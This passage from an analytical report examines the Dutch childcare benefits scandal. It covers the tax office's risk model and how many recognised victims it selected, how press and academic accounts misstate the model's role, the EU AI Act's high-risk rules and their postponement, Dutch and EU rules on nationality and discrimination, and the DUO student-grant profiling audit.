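The main difference was in how many applicants staff put on the watch list after the review. They added 233 of the 600 childcare applicants selected by the model, compared with 186 in the other group. The gap was widest among parents whose benefit staff had stopped, at 91 of 100 compared with 51 of 100. The office pointed out that being on the list seldom led to new requests for evidence.

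The finding of no harsher treatment has limited weight because staff also treated the comparison group harshly. By law, the office had to send a reminder before it could stop a benefit. In the model's childcare files, staff had sent a reminder to only 71 of the 221 parents who had not replied fully or at all. In the comparison group, they had sent one to 14 of 197.

Staff chose fixed numbers of files by outcome, for example 100 from each group in which a caseworker had stopped the benefit, so the comparison cannot show whether people selected by the model were more likely to lose their benefit. The office also did not examine whether the model had been right to select them or whether the caseworkers' decisions were correct.

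The housing benefit comparison was unsuitable because the office had often checked those people shortly before, and it asked for documents in only 12 of the 600 cases. The childcare comparison worked better, but the rule on high amounts also selected parents of foreign origin far more often. The files could not show whether both routes were harsher than a check on a randomly chosen family.

The study also left out the intent or gross negligence label, which had some of the worst consequences for parents. According to an earlier count by the office, 3,085 (about 12%) of the 26,054 childcare applications the model selected had led to the label. PwC counted 2,751 and cautioned that the label might have come from another check. There is no equivalent figure for the comparison group.

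### How many victims the model had selected

The office's own count from January 2024 gives a rough idea of how many people selected by the model were also recognised victims. The model selected nearly 93,000 applications, about 67,000 for housing benefit and 26,000 for childcare benefit. Caseworkers cut or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of cases, which for childcare means roughly 16,000 to 18,000 applications. According to *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, the selected applications came from more than 80,000 people, about 5,500 of whom were recognised victims.

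That is about 7% of the people selected. The figure understates the danger for parents using childcare, because most of the applications were for housing benefit.

The number of recognised victims later reached 44,000. The 5,500 make up 12.5% of that total, so the model had apparently not selected about seven in eight victims. This share is approximate because the overlap may have grown after January 2024. It also does not show what caused the harm, since a parent the model selected in 2016 may already have lost everything in a CAF investigation in 2014.

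The total is now also in dispute. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 people had wrongly received compensation. If this is correct, at most 24,000 of the 44,000 were rightly recognised, and the model's share depends on who the other 20,000 were. If they included none of the 5,500 people the model had selected, the share would rise to about 23%. If they included a proportionate number, 3,000 would remain and the share would still be 12.5%. It could be lower if people the model selected were more likely than others to have been wrongly compensated.

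### Who was exposed, and to what

One side of the argument over blame holds that the strict reading of the law and the decisions of staff determined how much harm a check could do. Without the model, caseworkers at the Benefits office would still have reviewed other files under the same rules. If the office had kept the model but recalculated the benefit from what parents had actually paid, selection would still have been unfair to some applicants, but it would rarely have ruined them. A November 2026 ruling in The Hague on the children of affected parents also depended on the reclaims.

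The other side replies that discrimination concerns who bears a harm, whatever its size. Whenever the model sent a caseworker the file of a single mother without Dutch nationality, it put her at risk of a ruinous demand for repayment and spared someone else.

The two arguments are compatible, and a rough estimate of their combined effect is possible. In 2014 the model led to about 24 extra selections per 1,000 parents of foreign origin. Over the whole period, caseworkers lowered the benefit in 63% of the childcare cases it selected. If that rate also applied to these parents, the model led to about 15 extra reductions per 1,000. Under a proportionate rule, many of those would have been small corrections instead of demands for a whole year's benefit. But most of the inequality would have remained without the model, because the other routes in the table produced about four-fifths of the extra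 checks.

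## How the case is retold and used in debates about AI rules, 2021 to 2026

Many accounts written for readers outside the Netherlands focus on the algorithm, although the model selected perhaps one in eight of the recognised victims. One of the earliest, Vice's *How a Discriminatory Algorithm Wrongly Accused Thousands of Families of Fraud* (2021), appeared a month after the cabinet resigned. In the text, Vice blamed the algorithm only "partially" and also described the 80/20 approach and the intent or gross negligence label. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, lists the article under the heading "Dutch Families Wrongfully Accused of Tax Fraud Due to Discriminatory Algorithm", which omits "partially".

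Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (March 2022) opens with Chermaine Leysner, a student with three small children, who received a letter in 2012 demanding that she repay more than €100,000 in benefit going back to 2008. The Benefits office did not start using the model until April 2013, so the model cannot have prompted that letter. Politico itself gave 2013 as the launch date and acknowledged that nobody knew why the office had pursued her.

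*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 43 disputes over AI systems, drawn from the AI Incident Database, academic studies and the press. Its summary of the Dutch case cites only one source, an earlier academic study of harm from AI. Relying on earlier summaries in this way can let a mistake survive for years.

### Four common claims

The most persistent mistake is the claim that the model treated dual nationality as a sign of fraud. The model's indicator counted anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch. Yet Vice wrote that the system flagged people with two nationalities as likely fraudsters, Politico called dual nationality "a big risk indicator", and Pi and colleagues still wrote in 2026 that the algorithm "treated dual-nationality as a risk factor". The confusion is understandable, because the Data Protection Authority's report also criticised the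 office's separate records of second nationalities.

The model selected Dutch parents with a second nationality more often than other parents, even though its nationality indicator gave them no extra points. The mistaken belief that the model scored dual nationality matters for the choice of remedy, because anyone who holds it would expect the disparity to disappear once the office deleted the indicator.

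Some accounts also claim that the system itself imposed the penalties, although a caseworker reviewed each selected file and decided on the benefit. Politico wrote that the authorities penalised families "over a mere suspicion of fraud" derived from the risk indicators, and Vice described automated systems that flagged people who then had to pay. Neither mentioned the caseworker. Marlies van Eck, a researcher who once worked for the national benefits department, described what computers had changed more accurately when she told Vice that an office with paper files could not have stopped people's payments from one moment to the next. The CAF investigations depended on that speed when the office stopped benefits for all of an agency's clients, but staff gave those orders.

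Most recognised victims were not among the people the algorithm selected, though Vice's headline and the database entry also imply that it accused the victims in general. This is harder to see because two figures happen to match. The model selected about 26,000 childcare applications, and Vice reported 26,000 wrongly accused families, but Vice's figure was an early count of all victims, including those the model had not selected.

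Few writers state outright that the algorithm brought down the cabinet, but they imply it by the order in which they recount events. Pi and colleagues describe the discriminatory algorithm, then an audit that confirmed the discrimination, then a parliamentary inquiry and the cabinet's resignation. However, the committee whose report preceded the resignation barely discussed the algorithm.

### Whether the algorithm serves as an excuse

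Some critics object to the emphasis on technology as well as to the factual errors. Nadia Benaissa of the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom told Vice that the blame belonged to the people who made and used the algorithm. She said systems can be "an easy and sort of cowardly way to take the blame off yourself". On this view, a story about a scoring model understates the responsibility of the politicians who refused a hardship clause, the officials who chose the strictest reading of the law and the judges who upheld it.

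OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories* traces the scandal to a political climate that treated people with low incomes and immigrant backgrounds as suspects. If that is right, removing one tool achieves little, because the government will introduce another. The article's example is a bill then before parliament, which opponents called "Super-SyRI". It would have let public bodies and private parties pool more data than SyRI had allowed.

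Defenders of the emphasis on the algorithm reply that it exposed profiling that parents could not have discovered themselves. Merel Koning and Tamilla Abdul-Aliyeva of Amnesty made this case in *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*, published on the website of EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. EU privacy law did not help them, because it gives people a right to information about the logic of a decision mainly when the decision is fully automated. The manual review that should have protected parents therefore also weakened their claim to an explanation.

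The defenders have a strong point about secrecy, since the tax administration told the privacy regulator in 2017 that it did not use nationality to select parents. There is also little sign that the algorithm served as an excuse within the Netherlands. The 2020 parliamentary committee blamed ministries, parliament and the courts. Pi and colleagues, who classified how institutions responded to criticism, recorded the Dutch authorities as justifying the algorithm and avoiding scrutiny, but not as denying responsibility. The critics' objection applies better to short summaries published abroad, whose readers may never learn that a family could lose a whole year's benefit over a missing document.

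### The EU AI Act

The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the European Parliament was still working on it when Politico's article appeared. The article shows politicians using the scandal in that debate for different purposes. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, called the scandal exactly what every government should fear. She argued that the Act would create the trust public services needed before they could use AI more widely.

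Renske Leijten, a Dutch member of parliament who had helped expose the scandal, thought the draft focused too much on companies supplying AI. She pointed out that the government had been responsible in this case. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green on the European Parliament's negotiating team, wanted organisations that use high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights and publish the results. She also told Politico that fraud prediction based on profiling "should just be banned".

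The final Act does not generally ban predicting benefit fraud, but Article 27 requires public bodies to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which covers the risks to the people affected, before they start using a high-risk system. Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. According to Recital 58, these uses are listed because applicants usually depend on the benefits and are in a weak position relative to the authority. Van Sparrentak thus got one of her two demands. The scandal may have helped, but the fact that politicians cited it does not show that they wrote any particular article because of it.

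The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, covers almost the same situation as the Dutch case, where the model only chose which applications a person would check. In that example, an AI system that flags benefit applications for possible errors or fraud is high-risk even when a caseworker takes over, because the flag determines who faces scrutiny, delay or suspension. The Commission issued its guidelines on high-risk systems as a draft for consultation, according to *Essential Services Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

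As of December 2026, the high-risk rules do not yet apply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The preamble to its official version, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervision. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published one of the standards, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

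Systems already in service when the rules start have longer to comply. Those intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030, unless their design changes significantly. A benefits office that introduced a copy of the Dutch model today could therefore run it for more than three years before it had to meet the Act's high-risk requirements. Privacy and equality law would still apply in the meantime.

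The amending law also lets public bodies reuse parts of a data protection impact assessment in the fundamental rights assessment, and it requires the EU's AI Office to prepare a questionnaire for them. These changes save work, but an assessment helps only if it is finished in time, and the Benefits office finished its assessment after it had stopped using the model.

### Dutch rules on algorithms and nationality

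The Dutch government that took office after the scandal promised an algorithm regulator within the Data Protection Authority to supervise public bodies and companies. OpenGlobalRights reported that the government also announced that public bodies would have to list their algorithms in a public register and carry out human rights impact assessments before using them. Journalists and researchers can use such a register to find out that a model exists, but a parent cannot learn from it alone that the model has selected her.

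The government also restricted the use of nationality in social security enforcement. The employee insurance agency, UWV, had used nationality in a risk model too, and in 2020 the Ministry of Social Affairs asked UWV and other agencies to list every use of such data. Under the ministry's rule, an agency may use nationality data for enforcement only if a law expressly allows it, the agency can show that it needs the data, and the use does not discriminate.

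In July 2021 the minister told parliament that the agencies had found no major failings. A member of parliament later objected that the agencies had investigated themselves, which eventually led to an audit by the government's own audit service, Auditdienst Rijk. *Nationaliteit in de Sociale Zekerheid* (2025) examined how the agencies had compiled their lists and what safeguards they had put in place, but did not test whether staff followed the rules in practice. It recommended that the ministry and the agencies agree which data could point to nationality indirectly, alone or in combination. It also called for clarity on how to inform people whom a risk model selects for investigation. Five years after the Data Protection Authority's report, the government had a clear rule on nationality itself, but its practice on proxies and disclosure was much less settled.

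### Why EU equality law fits the case poorly

A privacy regulator found the model discriminatory. That finding would have been harder to reach under EU equality law, as *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* explains. The EU's equality directives protect a fixed list of characteristics, which is shorter outside employment. For access to goods and services, the list covers only sex and racial or ethnic origin. It does not include nationality or income, although the model disproportionately selected people on low incomes.

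A parent could argue that discrimination by nationality amounts to discrimination by ethnic origin. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar argument in *Jyske Finans*, where a lender required an extra identity check from an EU citizen born outside the EU. The court found no direct discrimination because it did not consider country of birth inseparable from ethnic origin. A parent would face the same difficulty with the Dutch indicator, which did not distinguish between foreign nationalities.

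The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights has an open list of protected characteristics, but it binds member states only when they are implementing EU law. The General Data Protection Regulation is EU law and requires fair processing of personal data, so the Data Protection Authority could invoke the Charter's ban on discrimination.

The type of discrimination also matters because a public body can almost never justify direct discrimination under EU law. Openly using a protected characteristic is normally direct discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, and a public body can justify such a rule if it is a necessary and proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Although the model used nationality openly, the Authority analysed the case as indirect discrimination because nationality alone did not determine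 whether someone was entitled to the benefit.

The Benefits office failed to justify the indicator, but another office might argue that its model predicts errors accurately. According to the legal analysis, accuracy means little when the data are a biased record of what the model is supposed to predict. That objection applies to the Dutch training data, in which applications were often labelled "incorrect" because they had failed an excessively strict review.

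Discrimination is also hard to prove. Parents who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. Under the Court of Justice's case law, such secrecy can help shift the burden of proof to the authority, but somebody must first suspect discrimination and bring a claim.

### Human review and a ban on nationality data

Two common proposals are to keep a person in charge of decisions and to forbid the use of nationality. Alexandra van Huffelen, the digital minister, previously responsible for the tax administration, told Politico that a person should always handle AI-based government decisions afterwards. The Benefits office already met that condition, but the all-or-nothing reading of the law left its caseworkers little room to be lenient, so human review could have prevented much of the harm only if the rules had been different.

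A ban on nationality data would have removed one source of unequal treatment, but people without Dutch nationality were still over-represented among the highest scores a year after the office deleted the nationality indicator. Amnesty's proposed ban therefore also covers proxies. A ban on proxies is harder to apply, because income, address and family size can all reveal something about origin, and a model without such data could predict very little.

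An agency has to measure the effects of its indicators to know which ones are a problem, and this requires data on people's origin. The amended AI Act allows organisations that use high-risk systems, and no longer only the providers, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Act requires safeguards, including deleting the data once the bias has been corrected, but does not oblige these organisations to test for bias. A workable ban on using nationality would keep it out of the scoring but allow it in checks on the results.

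### DUO's three-factor rule

The Dutch student grant agency, DUO, discriminated with a much simpler method. From 2012 to 2023 it checked whether students who received a grant for living away from home really did. According to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025), a fixed rule gave each student between 0 and 180 points based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents scored higher. DUO classed a score of 60 or more as high risk, and staff used the risk categories to select students for investigation.

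The rule contained no information about nationality or origin, and it was not trained on data. It scored more than 350,000 students. In 2024 the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background and announced €61 million in compensation.

The researchers wanted to know whether an auditor could have found the problem without data on students' origin. They used software to search data on 214,599 students from 2014 for groups that the rule treated very differently. They found three such groups and used figures from the national statistics office to estimate how many students in each had a non-European background.

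| Group found by the software, 2014 | Students | Classed as high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Largely students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, living closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The differences in the third column are unsurprising, because the software was designed to detect them. The last column is more informative, because the software had no data on origin. The group that the rule most often classed as high risk also had by far the largest share of students with a non-European background. Living near one's parents was a proxy for origin, even though it seems relevant to whether a student has really left home.

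Holstege and colleagues could not tell from these data how well the rule identified misuse, because DUO had manually reviewed only 3,179 students. For nearly all other students, nobody knew whether the grant was justified.

The researchers list the AI Act among the laws that prohibit this type of profiling. It is doubtful that the Act applies to DUO's rule, because its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Regulation aimed at machine learning would probably also not have covered the Benefits office's simple rule of checking high benefit amounts. In 2014, that rule led to almost as many extra checks on parents of foreign origin as the model did.
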